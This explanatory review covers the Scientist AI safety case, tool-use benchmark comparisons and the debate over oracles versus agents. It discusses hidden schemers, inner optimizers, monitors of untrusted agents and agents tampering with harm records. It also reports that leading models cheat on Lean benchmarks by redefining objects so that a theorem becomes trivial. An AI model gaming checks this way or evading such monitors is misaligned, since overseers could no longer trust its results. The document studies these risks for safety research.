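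The formal definition builds on the earlier idea of a goal as an arbitrary preference. It uses relabelings of possible futures that change neither the past nor any prior probability, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. A consequence-invariant predictor gives the same answers to the relabeled questions as to the original ones. A consequence-invariant training process treats a predictor and its relabeled version alike.

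In the paper's example, a marker moves left or right along a number line, one step at a time, and the predictor's published forecasts influence the direction. A predictor that treats left and right alike can't steer the marker toward +5 from both sides, because reflecting the number line would turn this into steering toward −5. But it could steer toward zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on a suitable symmetry. The paper doesn't establish how many symmetries exist in realistic cases, and events such as a power cut or a stolen password have no obvious mirror image.

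The paper proves that the exact posterior has this invariance. A partly trained network usually won't, so the paper requires the training process to have it instead. It acknowledges that this is hard to verify by testing a system from outside, and that it doesn't establish exactly how the formal definition relates to the plain-language rule.

### What the guardrail releases

A scaffold sits between the predictor and its users. Before it releases an answer, it asks the predictor how likely some specified harm is if the answer goes out, and how likely the harm is if it doesn't. This check is the guardrail. If release would increase the log-odds of harm by a threshold α or more, the scaffold withholds the answer. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio.)

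Suppose that publishing a recipe would raise the risk of a poisoning from 1 to 2 percent. The log-odds would increase by about 0.70, so a guardrail with α set at 0.5 would withhold the recipe. It would also withhold an answer that raised the risk from one in a million to two in a million, since the log-odds would increase by about 0.69. Log-odds therefore make the guardrail sensitive to relative increases in small risks. If a forecast would affect its own outcome, as in a bank run, the scaffold can choose among the self-consistent forecasts by a published rule, such as preferring the least harmful one.

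The same check can screen the actions of another AI. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Bengio suggested using the predictor as a monitor that rejects dangerous inputs or outputs of untrusted agents. Bengio and colleagues had specified that such a monitor must be at least as capable as the agent it guards, so the plan requires a predictor that is both safe and able to keep up with the best agents.

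Small risks can also add up. If α is 0.05 and each answer increases the log-odds of harm by 0.01, the guardrail releases every answer. If these effects accumulate, a thousand answers increase the log-odds by 10, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 22,000. The safety case therefore sets a second threshold, A_safe, for the entire deployment. A predictor is "dangerous" if using it behind its guardrail would increase the log-odds of the specified harm by more than A_safe, compared with withholding every answer.

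### The bound

The guardrail gets its estimates of harm from the predictor, so a bad enough predictor could approve its own harmful answers. The safety case has to show that training is unlikely to produce one. Training involves chance, beginning with the random numbers that fill the network at the start, so the same procedure can end in many different predictors. Bengio and colleagues prove that, at every step of training,

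P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both terms rely on sorting predictors into narrow bands by loss, so that those in the same band fit the posterior about equally well. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band among random networks, before training. C_bad limits how many times larger training can make the fraction of dangerous predictors within a band.

Some invented numbers illustrate the bound. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training enriches that fraction by at most a thousandfold, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could enrich it a billionfold, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative because every probability is at most 1. Nobody has measured either the fraction or the enrichment for a real system.

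The proof is correct and takes only a few lines. Before training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The overall probability is a weighted average across the bands, so it can't exceed the largest value in any band. The paper calls the theorem "algebraic" once its main condition is granted. The difficult part is showing that the two terms are small.

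The paper argues that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In its example, a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and the harm requires it to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If 1 percent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

The paper calls this number illustrative and notes that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, however, the number is much less reassuring. Neural networks apply what they learn to similar cases, so a network that fails to recognize emotional dependence as harmful may fail in all 10,000 turns for that one reason. If one predictor in 100 had this flaw, the dangerous fraction would be one in 100. The paper acknowledges that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous and predicts that it will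 be rare.

An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument, representing a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. The predictor is dangerous only if an unusually large share of the arrow's squared length lies along the harm-related dimensions. If 100 of 10,000 dimensions are harm-related and the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, the typical share is 1 percent, and the paper's formula puts the chance of a share of 5 percent or more below 1 in 10⁸⁹. With 400 harm-related dimensions, the typical share is 4 percent and that chance rises to about 1 in 420. These numbers are again invented, but they show how quickly the protection can vanish. The authors acknowledge that the protection can also fail if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

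The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal favoring harmful predictors. Any enrichment would have to come from an accidental correlation between danger and something training responds to, such as a network's fit to the data. This argument is plausible, but it limits only deliberate selection, and accidental correlations can be strong. One proposed check is to test whether features visible during training can predict which networks in a band fall into a stand-in for the dangerous group.

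The terms would be hard to measure even with a working system. Random networks almost never have a low loss, so sampling them reveals little about the bands that contain well-trained predictors. Researchers could search those bands for dangerous examples. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

| Step in the safety case | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
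| The predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
| Confident answers that the posterior doesn't support become rare | Proved, if the predictor approaches the posterior |
| "X is true" keeps its ordinary meaning in the network | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every loss band | Argued informally |
| Training doesn't greatly enrich the dangerous fraction | Assumed, with informal arguments |
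| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if C_bad is finite |
| A guardrail using the exact posterior keeps total risk within A_safe | Assumed |

A simpler result holds even if the claim about enrichment is false. If training makes the predictor converge to the posterior, and a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe, then the real system becomes safe in the limit. But every real system will operate before that limit, where the result does not guarantee safety.

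### Hidden goals and unspoken knowledge

Bengio and colleagues also answer a series of objections in their paper. Because they are the designers and chose the objections themselves, their replies are no substitute for outside criticism.

One objection is that a predictor trained for accuracy might learn to make the world easier to predict. The reply is that training uses a fixed dataset, so changing the world would not improve the predictor's training score. This is a good answer to the problem of oracles that cause the events they forecast, as long as developers keep the results of deployment out of training.

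A harder objection is that a goal-seeking process, which researchers call an inner optimizer, could emerge inside the network even though nothing rewarded it. According to the safety case, such a process could do serious harm only by making many coordinated errors about risk, whatever its origin. Those errors would add to the loss, because the design reserves a minimum share of training for questions about safety. They would also have to follow one of the rare patterns that R_shell covers. This reply therefore depends on R_shell and C_bad being small.

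The hidden agent might instead be part of the posterior. Some theories that fit the data could describe a schemer who behaves normally until a certain date. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that the complexity of such theories lowers their prior probability. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior probability, so 10 extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely, and an elaborate plan would need far more bits. They still considered the threat poorly understood. The 2026 paper adds that a predictor can assign high probability to a schemer's existence without being one. If the evidence pointed to a hidden schemer, an honest predictor would predict harm from it, and the guardrail would become more cautious.

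A separate problem is that a network might internally represent the fact that a bridge is about to fail while its answers reflect only what an inspector would write. Alignment researchers call getting such knowledge out "eliciting latent knowledge". Scientist AI partly addresses this by having the reasoning written as statements in ordinary language. The predictor assigns a probability to each statement, and these probabilities feed into the final answer. Training penalizes inconsistent probabilities, so a plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should increase the loss.

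The paper concedes that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a network may hold information that it can't express in words. It argues that the safety case can still hold, because a dangerous hidden process would either show up in the written explanations or produce a coordinated pattern of errors, and such patterns should be rare. This argument also depends on R_shell and C_bad.

### When an honest estimate is wrong

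The bound covers only danger that comes from the predictor departing from the posterior. It excludes harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The definition of a dangerous predictor also uses the posterior's estimate of the probability of harm, not the true probability. If the dataset contains no sign that a chemical is toxic, the posterior may assign a low probability of harm to its use, and the theorem does not protect against that error.

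An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), addresses part of this gap. It covers how a guardrail can limit the true probability of harm when the correct theory of the world is unknown. The paper's analogy is a committee of wise people in which one unidentified member holds the correct theory. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. Acting on the most pessimistic member's estimate is always safe, but that member's theory may be barely credible. The solution is to use the estimate of the most pessimistic member whose theory is still plausible.

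In the following invented example, three theories disagree about whether a proposed action is harmful.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% | 0.007 |
| B | 25% | 10% | 0.025 |
| C | 5% | 90% | 0.045 |

A guardrail that averages the predictions adds up the products and gets a 7.7 percent chance of harm. One of the paper's cautious guardrails instead picks the theory with the largest product, which is C, and uses its prediction of 90 percent. Bengio and colleagues prove that, once there is enough data, this cautious estimate is at least as high as the true probability, but the proof doesn't establish how much data is enough. It also requires the observations to be independent draws from one unchanging source and the true theory to have a prior probability above zero.

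Data from an agent at work isn't independent, since each action affects what the agent sees next, so the guardrail uses a different rule for that case. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that holds at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to the threshold in the 2026 paper.) It then uses the highest prediction of harm among the theories it keeps. With α at 0.1, it keeps A and B and estimates a 10 percent chance of harm. Lowering α to 0.04 adds C and raises the estimate to 90 percent.

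If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never too low, however long the agent runs. Meeting this condition can make the guardrail very cautious. For example, if the true theory had a prior probability of one in a million and a developer wanted 99 percent confidence, α would have to be below one in 100 million, and the guardrail would have to include some very far-fetched theories in its estimate.

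A small simulation tested these rules, with 10,000 runs for each guardrail. An agent chose among 10 actions for up to 25 steps and learned which ones gave the highest rewards, but any reward above a certain level set off an explosion that ended the run. With α near zero, the cautious guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely set off an explosion but collected little reward. With α near 1, it blocked almost nothing and explosions were frequent. At intermediate settings, it performed about as well as simple averaging, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. The theorem held, but in this test the extra caution brought no clear advantage at the settings where the agent could still get much done.

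Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many deaths when it permitted actions with up to a 10 percent risk of death. An agent that takes a 10 percent risk 25 times has about a 93 percent chance of dying. The 2026 paper's threshold for an entire deployment is meant to limit this accumulated risk, but the paper assumes that the ideal guardrail stays within the threshold.

The earlier paper also considers an agent that tampers with the record of harm. As long as the record is accurate, no amount of data can distinguish the theory "this variable shows harm" from the theory "this variable shows *recorded* harm". A cautious enough guardrail keeps both theories, so it can block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harmful. But the paper also lists unsolved problems, including how to compute the posterior, how to avoid extreme overcaution, and how to stop an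 agent from finding loopholes in a neural network's estimates.

### Tools, agents and the missing prototype

The 2026 safety case doesn't cover several other dangers, including people deliberately using an honest predictor to do harm. It offers no guarantee against questions designed to fool the system. It covers only one predictor at a time, so it doesn't show that several interacting predictors would be safe together. The theorem also doesn't extend to agents built on top of the predictor, such as an agent that might use it to check each action, which is one of several designs that separate planning from acting.

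The predictor can use tools under certain conditions, which Bengio and colleagues give in an appendix:

- Each tool call must help the system answer the current question more accurately.
- The result may enter the predictor only as information on which to base its answer, and new documents must go through contextualization first.
- The calls must not train the predictor to steer the world. If a trained component chooses which tools to call, its measure of success must be a closer match to the posterior and not some effect in the world.

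Read-only tools fit these conditions best. Suppose the owner of the broken dishwasher asks whether a certain pump will fit. The scaffold could fetch the manual, add the record "The manufacturer's manual states that this model takes pump B", and ask the predictor again. A separate component picks the searches. Developers could train it to find the most informative pages, but they couldn't reward it for the owner buying a pump or reporting that the machine works.

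This last restriction matters for capability because it rules out the outcome-based training behind today's agents. According to the appendix, training the predictor this way would bring back the pressure the design is meant to remove. Scientist AI could therefore look things up, but it couldn't learn a long task by trial and error in the world. Explicit scaffold code or a person would have to direct such a task.

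In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that science could proceed this way. The system would maintain several theories, propose experiments likely to distinguish between them, and leave people to run the experiments. A separate check would reject dangerous or unethical proposals. LawZero describes the general arrangement as "a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator", with one part producing ideas and another judging them. The 2026 paper also argues that contextualized data keeps everything a language model needs to predict text, so in principle the predictor shouldn't lose any ability. The paper doesn't test whether current training methods can achieve this.

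*AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (September 2026) gives Scientist AI a more limited role. In its example, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor would estimate the consequences, but independent verification and operational controls would still be necessary. This caution seems right, because the safety case has so many untested assumptions.

No one appears to have published results from a trained Scientist AI yet. The 2026 paper leaves empirical tests to future work. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing resources, which it said would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. MATS, a research fellowship program, lists projects on uncertainty estimation and "truthification" for Scientist AI. Until a prototype can be compared with an ordinary language model, no one can measure how much the training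 rules reduce its ability.

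## Experiments that compare the same model with and without tools

Without a Scientist AI prototype to test, the closest available experiment is to give an ordinary language model the same tasks with and without tools. The model doesn't change, so the difference between its scores roughly measures how much capability an answer-only restriction removes. The gain from tools ranges from about 3 percentage points on some tests to 98 on others, depending mostly on what the model lacks without them.

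### Formal proofs in one answer or many steps

The most detailed comparison uses Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose checker accepts a proof only if every logical step follows. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the technology company Meta, contains 341 theorems from 24 advanced mathematical sources. Experts wrote each theorem in Lean and left one or more proofs blank. The model receives the theorem, the surrounding definitions and the textbook's proof in ordinary language, and must fill the blanks with proofs that Lean accepts. The proof often relies on smaller results missing from Mathlib, Lean's standard library, so the model usually has to prove those first.

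With the full set of tools, a model can read and edit files, search Mathlib, run pieces of Lean code, and build the whole project to get a list of errors, but it has no internet access. It works until it reports a result or has used $200 of computing at public prices. The scaffold then copies only the solution files into a fresh workspace, where a separate program checks whether the model proved the original theorem. This check matters because Arnal and colleagues observe that many leading models tend to cheat, for example by redefining a mathematical object so that the theorem becomes trivial.

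In the condition without tools, two models attempted the 230 tasks with a single blank. Each model received all the material in one request and had to return a finished proof without running or revising anything.

| Model | One answer, no tools | Full tool loop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 6 of 230 (2.6%) | 163 of 230 (70.9%) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 3 of 230 (1.3%) | 148 of 230 (64.3%) |

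The nine proofs that succeeded without tools were for easy tasks that all nine models in the benchmark solved with tools. Sol produced six of those proofs. In the full loop, it needed a median of 19 turns to solve the same six tasks, compared with 102 for its typical success.

The models may have known the mathematics and still scored low, because these proofs are long and Lean rejects a proof with an error anywhere in it. GPT-6 Astra, the best model in the benchmark, used a median of about 270 lines for the single-blank tasks it solved. If each line had a 99 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, a 270-line proof would pass about 7 percent of the time. Most human experts would also struggle to write that much Lean without running it.

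The two conditions differ in more than tools, since the full loop also adds the chance to revise and far more computing. Arnal and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on a panel of 72 tasks, in which they kept the loop and the $200 limit and removed only certain tools.

| Tools available | Tasks solved by Sol | Tasks solved by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All tools (three runs) | 43, 44, 43 | 38, 36, 38 |
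| No Mathlib search | 44 | 35 |
| No code runner | 45 | 36 |
| No project build | 39 | 24 |
| No code runner or project build | 4 | 1 |
| File tools only | 1 | 1 |

Removing the search tool changed little, partly because the models read the library's files instead. Sol's median rose from about 7 file reads per run to 55. The two ways of running Lean could also partly replace each other. When the build command was missing, Sol used the code runner to reconstruct it on 26 of the 72 tasks.

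When both were gone, the models could still search, edit and reason at length, but they couldn't find out whether a proof worked. Sol's total fell from 43 or 44 to 4. This is better evidence about tools than the first experiment, because the budget was still $200 per task. The model may not have spent it all, since it had less reason to continue without error messages. Each reduced set of tools had only one run, so differences of one or two tasks mean little, but repeated runs with all tools varied far too little to explain a fall of about 40.

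### Facts the model doesn't know

Giving a model information helps only when the model doesn't already know it. In another part of *AutoformBench*, Claude Opus 5 solved 204 of the 341 tasks with the textbook and 200 without it, while Gemini solved 136 with it and 133 without it. Both models opened the textbook in more than 93 percent of the runs where they had it. Arnal and colleagues attribute the small difference to how much mathematics the models already know.

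The benefit is much larger when a question depends on a detail in one particular document. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) has 1,011 multiple-choice questions about computer-science papers. The model starts from one paper and must follow citations to one or two others that contain the answer, in a neighborhood averaging about 311 papers. Its seven tools let it search by keyword, view a paper's abstract, list its references or sections, read a section, write itself a note, and submit an answer. It has at most 20 turns, 200,000 tokens and 30 points for tool calls, and reading a section uses 5 points.

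Three of the 19 models also answered the questions from memory and with every tool except keyword search.

| Model | No tools | All tools except keyword search | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 18.3% | 53.3% | 56.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.7% | 54.8% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.3 codex | 48.6% | 79.3% | 82.5% |

Letting the model follow references and read sections added 23 to 35 points, and keyword search added another 3 to 10. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so the wrong options, which Park and colleagues designed to look plausible, may have misled DeepSeek-chat when it had no tools.

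Tools can also expose weaknesses that a simple question would not. With all seven tools, Qwen3-32B answered only 13.3 percent of the questions correctly, and in 45 percent of its runs it never opened a section of any paper. Gemini 3 Flash exceeded the token limit before answering in about 28 percent of its runs, and these counted as failures. When a question needed two papers, Gemma-4-31B opened both only 52 percent of the time, but when it did, it answered correctly 86 percent of the time. Gemma would therefore benefit more from better searching than from better reasoning about what it reads.

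A new programming language can help show whether a model fails because it lacks facts or because it lacks feedback. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 155 programming problems in Cangjie and scored their solutions on hidden tests. Huawei released Cangjie in June 2024, and little public code exists for it. Qwen3-Max solved 7.7 percent of the problems from memory and 52.9 percent with up to five rounds of searching the official documentation.

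A fuller scaffold also let the model browse the documentation by chapter, look up types, run code and try solutions on sample tests, which raised its score to 73.6 percent. When Shen and colleagues removed the ability to run code and try solutions, the score fell to 53.6 percent. So for this model, documentation accounted for about 45 points of the gain, and feedback from running code and testing solutions accounted for about 20.

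Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45.2 percent of the same problems without tools and 81.9 percent with the full scaffold. It gained less than Qwen3-Max because it was already better at Cangjie. Qwen3-Max also gained less when it had to repair a faulty Cangjie program, rising from 62.5 to 81.3 percent on 32 problems, probably because the faulty program contained much of the syntax it needed.

### Calculations that allow no mistakes

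A model can have every fact it needs and still fail because the calculation is too long. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) isolates this problem with a puzzle. A hidden formula is a list of terms. Each active term tests whether three of 12 switches are all on, and the output depends on whether the number of active terms that pass is odd or even. The model receives the first *g* terms and 32 example inputs with their outputs, and must work out which three switches the next term tests. There are 220 possibilities, so a random guess succeeds about 0.45 percent of the time.

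To find the next term, the model evaluates the known terms for each example, cancels their effect on the output, and looks for a pattern in what remains. When 255 terms are known, about half are active in each example. The model must therefore make about 4,000 small checks, and one mistake reverses the result for that example. The next table shows how many answers two leading models got right with and without the ability to run code.

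| Known terms | Sol, no code | Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Server errors ended four more of Sol's runs with code at 255 terms. Even if those count as failures, Sol's score is 88 percent.

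Writing code might help simply by making a model think more systematically, or by giving it another chance to look at its answer. Koplow and colleagues tested this with two smaller models, versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Each model first solved a step by running code. The researchers then left the successful program and its output in the model's context, turned off code execution, and asked for the next step. The models could revise their answer up to three times.

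The 4-billion-parameter model fell from 0.2 percent to zero, while the larger one stayed at 0.4 percent. Neither did better than guessing, so reflection without execution didn't help. The experiment didn't test a leading model, which might follow the program by hand more accurately. But Sol and Opus also failed on the longer puzzles without code, so reflection alone probably wouldn't help them.

An answer-only system could recover some of this gain by writing the program and having its user run it and paste back the result. For the 30-billion-parameter model, one execution was often enough even with 127 known terms. Relaying results by hand would be exhausting for Lean proofs, where the user might have to pass a hundred or more messages between the model and the checker.

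### More attempts and more computing

Feedback is useful partly because it prompts a model to try again. In the *AutoformBench* experiments, a model that gave up before using a tenth of its budget was normally told to continue. If the first time a model gave up on a task had counted as final, Gemini's total would have dropped from 179 of the 341 tasks to 138 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 180 to 141, while Opus 5's would have stayed the same.

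Starting over helped much less, and most of the useful attempts built on earlier errors. Across three full runs on the 72-task panel, Sol solved 45 different tasks, only one more than in its best single run.

Computing power matters a lot even with the same tools. Arnal and colleagues found that Sol solved 201 of the 341 tasks at its highest tested reasoning setting but only 114 at a medium setting. An experiment will therefore overstate the benefit of tools if the model with tools also gets far more time to think. The comparison between one answer and a full Lean loop has this problem, as does *AgentHop*, whose condition without tools allows only a single turn.

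The switch puzzle is a better control. With 31 known terms, Koplow and colleagues found that the small models' average token use differed by at most about 35 percent between the two conditions. The larger model often used fewer tokens with code because it didn't have to write out the calculation. Extra computation therefore can't explain much of the gain from using code.

### Exam questions gain less

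*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, describes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, each question has a clear answer that a quick internet search won't find. Developers commonly report one score for reasoning alone and another with tools. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the tools include searching the web, opening pages and running code, with a limit of 3 million tokens.

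| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain in points | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.0% | 13.0 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% |

R&D World (2026) took the scores for GPT-5.5 and the three later Claude models from the developers' system cards and launch documents. The DeepSeek scores come from the company's model card, as quoted in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*. The 40.0 percent score for Opus 4.6 is less reliable because it comes from a blog post by the software vendor Powerdrill.

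Among these Claude models, the gap between scores with and without tools is narrowing. It shrank from 13.0 to 8.1 points between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and from 7.9 to 5.5 between Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Mythos 5 in June. Mythos 5 scored higher than Mythos Preview only without tools. The DeepSeek model gained 17.3 points from tools, so the narrowing isn't a general trend.

Newer models may know more of what older ones had to look up. They may also have seen some of the test questions and answers during training. Anthropic acknowledges that test answers published online can enter a model's training data and inflate its scores. A memorized answer helps most when the model can't look anything up, so such leaks could narrow the gap between scores with and without tools without any improvement in reasoning.

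Online answers can also inflate the score with tools. A model that searches for an obscure chemistry question may find a page that discusses the exam and gives the answer. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used several safeguards:

1. A blocklist prevented the search and page-opening tools from reaching known sources of exam answers.
2. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read every transcript and flagged cases where Opus seemed to have found an answer in material about the exam.
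3. Staff checked the flagged transcripts and marked confirmed cases as wrong.

An improved version of this check later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1 to 53.0 percent. Marking such answers wrong can also be too strict, because the model might have solved the question anyway. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic found 11 contaminated answers in a run that used a team of agents. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, 8 answers were still right. The known corrections are small, but leaks that the checks missed still affect the scores.

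The developers' settings also differ. According to a summary page titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, Sonnet 4.5 graded Opus 4.6's answers, while Opus 4.6 graded Mythos Preview's. Differences of a point or two between models therefore deserve little weight.

On some other tests, newer models gain more from tools. Anthropic gave two Claude models questions about figures in biology papers, with and without a tool for cropping images. Cropping adds no information, but it lets the model examine part of a picture separately. The tool raised Opus 4.5's score from 56.6 to 69.4 percent and the newer Opus 4.6's from 58.0 to 78.3 percent, slightly above human experts' 77 percent. On a set of college-level questions with images, the same tool added only 3.4 points to Opus 4.6's score. A better model may need a tool less but may also use it more skillfully, and either effect can be the larger one.

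### Actions outside the workspace

All of these gains came from tools that look things up or work in a disposable workspace. The Lean models edited temporary files, the puzzle code ran in an isolated environment, and the *AgentHop* models read papers. Of the five access levels, answering with read-only tools was enough to produce these gains.

But read-only tools don't make a system an oracle. Sol can spend a hundred turns writing, testing and repairing a proof, which is strongly goal-directed behavior even though nothing outside the workspace changes. Sol probably learned to work this way through outcome-based training, which the rules for Scientist AI exclude. These experiments therefore don't show that Scientist AI could gain as much from the same tools.

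These comparisons also provide almost no information about the value of tools that change the outside world. If the task is to issue a refund, a system that can't issue refunds scores zero, so comparing it with an agent only shows that it lacks the tool. Developers instead test agents in simulated environments. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 completed 72.7 percent of tasks on a virtual computer, 68.0 percent on copies of websites such as online shops, and 91.9 percent of retail customer-service tasks with simulated customers. These scores measure how often an agent succeeds in a simulation, but not how much more it accomplishes than a good adviser would.

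A more useful experiment would compare people who carry out an oracle's advice with people who hand the same job to an agent. It would record the results, the mistakes and the time each person spent. None of the paired experiments above includes this comparison. For a single refund, an agent with direct access would probably save a few minutes of labor but achieve nothing the person couldn't. For thousands of refunds, or a fault that needs a response within seconds, the person would limit how fast the work could be done.

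### Models trained to expect tools

Removing tools from a model that learned to rely on them may make it look worse than a model trained to answer without them. A programmer who always tests code may write a careless first draft, because the test will catch any mistakes. A model that learned to work this way would lose more from being limited to a single answer than one that had practiced getting it right the first time.

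Some indirect evidence suggests that a model's familiarity with its tools matters. Arnal and colleagues found that Opus 5 solved 211 tasks in their own scaffold and 218 in Claude Code, the scaffold made by the model's developer, usually with the same mathematical approach. They suggest that training with Claude Code's tools may be one reason for the difference, but they couldn't separate this from differences in the prompt and in how the scaffold summarizes long conversations.

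The best control would be two models with the same data and training compute, one trained to answer alone and the other trained to use tools, each tested under the conditions it was trained for. The paired experiments instead measure how much worse a present-day model performs without its tools. This probably overstates how much less capable a model would be if it were designed as an oracle from the start.

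The experiments also lack a common scale, so a gain of 68 points on Lean proofs and one of 5.5 points on an exam can't be averaged to measure what tool use adds in general. Some researchers therefore convert such gains into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement.

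## Estimates and forecasts of what tool use adds

Long before anyone calculated such a factor, people used arguments to forecast how much agents would gain over tools. In the best-known forecast, Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) predicted that agents would be both more useful and more intelligent. The claim about intelligence matters more for oracles, because people can make up for an inconvenient system by doing more of the work themselves, but they can't improve its advice by carrying it out carefully.

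### Why agents might be more useful

Gwern argues that people mostly want results. Drivers, for example, want to be at their destination, and they put up with directions because they still have to drive there. Companies will therefore prefer a system that completes the task itself.

A person in the process also limits its speed. Gwern applies Amdahl's law from computer engineering, under which speeding up one step of a process can save at most the time that step takes. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, even an infinitely fast algorithm would only double the firm's speed.

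As an AI gets faster, human approval takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose an AI takes ten minutes to investigate a refund request and a clerk takes one minute to approve it. Removing the clerk cuts the total from 11 minutes to 10. If a better AI needs only six seconds, removing the clerk makes the process 11 times as fast. Approval time matters much less when another step is slow. A drug trial takes years, so a day spent reviewing its design hardly changes when the results arrive.

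A person working with a program may eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. According to Gwern, by around 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. But chess has a clear winner, and a program can practice it millions of times. In work that lacks these features, it's harder to know when the human check has stopped helping.

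Gwern adds that a firm may replace people with an AI that is cheap or fast enough, even if it is worse in many respects. The spread of agents is therefore weak evidence that they make better decisions.

### Why agents might be more intelligent

The general argument is short. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever some action helps. Gwern attaches a condition, which is that the agent needs enough experience to learn when acting is pointless. The essay then lists the kinds of action that might help, starting inside the model and moving outward:

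- **Computation.** A network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, and can spend longer on hard questions than on easy ones.
- **Training.** It can choose which examples to study. A network that already recognizes dogs gains little from another dog photo.
- **New data.** It can request the examples that would teach it the most.
- **Design.** It can search for better settings and architectures for itself or a successor.
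- **Experiments.** It can try something, observe the result and use that to decide what to try next.

Choosing data can save an enormous amount of work. Suppose a drug is safe below some dose and toxic above it, and a laboratory wants to locate the threshold to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it tests doses at random, it needs on the order of 1,000 tests. If it always tests the middle of the range that remains, it needs ten, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. In general, for a precision of ε, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/ε to log(1/ε). (This assumes that every test gives a correct result. Noisy tests would need repeating.)

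Gwern's example of learning by acting is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then played against itself, explored positions that those games didn't contain, and became better than any person.

These advantages are real, but the argument uses "agent" broadly. Nearly every language model has attention, a mechanism for concentrating on parts of the input, even if the model only answers questions. A developer can let a program select training data and still release an oracle. AlphaGo played itself on a simulated board. Most of the listed advantages are therefore reasons to use outcome-based training and read-only tools, and very few are reasons to let a system change anything outside its workspace. Physical experiments are the main exception, though even there an oracle could name the next dose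 and a technician could test it.

Gwern also concedes that reinforcement learning is harder to implement, can need far more computing power, and is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

### Byrnes's reply about coordination

If agents are better in both ways, a world that sticks to oracles has a coordination problem, because everyone must agree to forgo the better technology and anyone can gain by cheating. The researcher Steve Byrnes (2019), in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, accepted that the problem was real and denied that it counted against oracles. He assumed that someone had already found a way to build a capable oracle that gives honest answers, and offered five reasons to want one anyway:

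1. People could ask the oracle how to build a better oracle, or a safe agent, and make the changes themselves.
2. Every safe design will have a more powerful and less safe rival. Society will have to coordinate at some point, and it could do so once it has oracles.
3. Turning an oracle into an unrestricted agent should take more technical work than removing the restraints from a cautious agent, which a single rogue employee might manage.
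4. A rule that general-purpose AI may only display pixels on a screen is simple, and outside auditors might be able to check it. A rule that agents must have a "low impact" would be blurry.
5. The arrangement may only have to last until AI has made all present thinking about AI obsolete. Byrnes hated this argument, which he called an excuse for recklessness, but thought it contained some truth.

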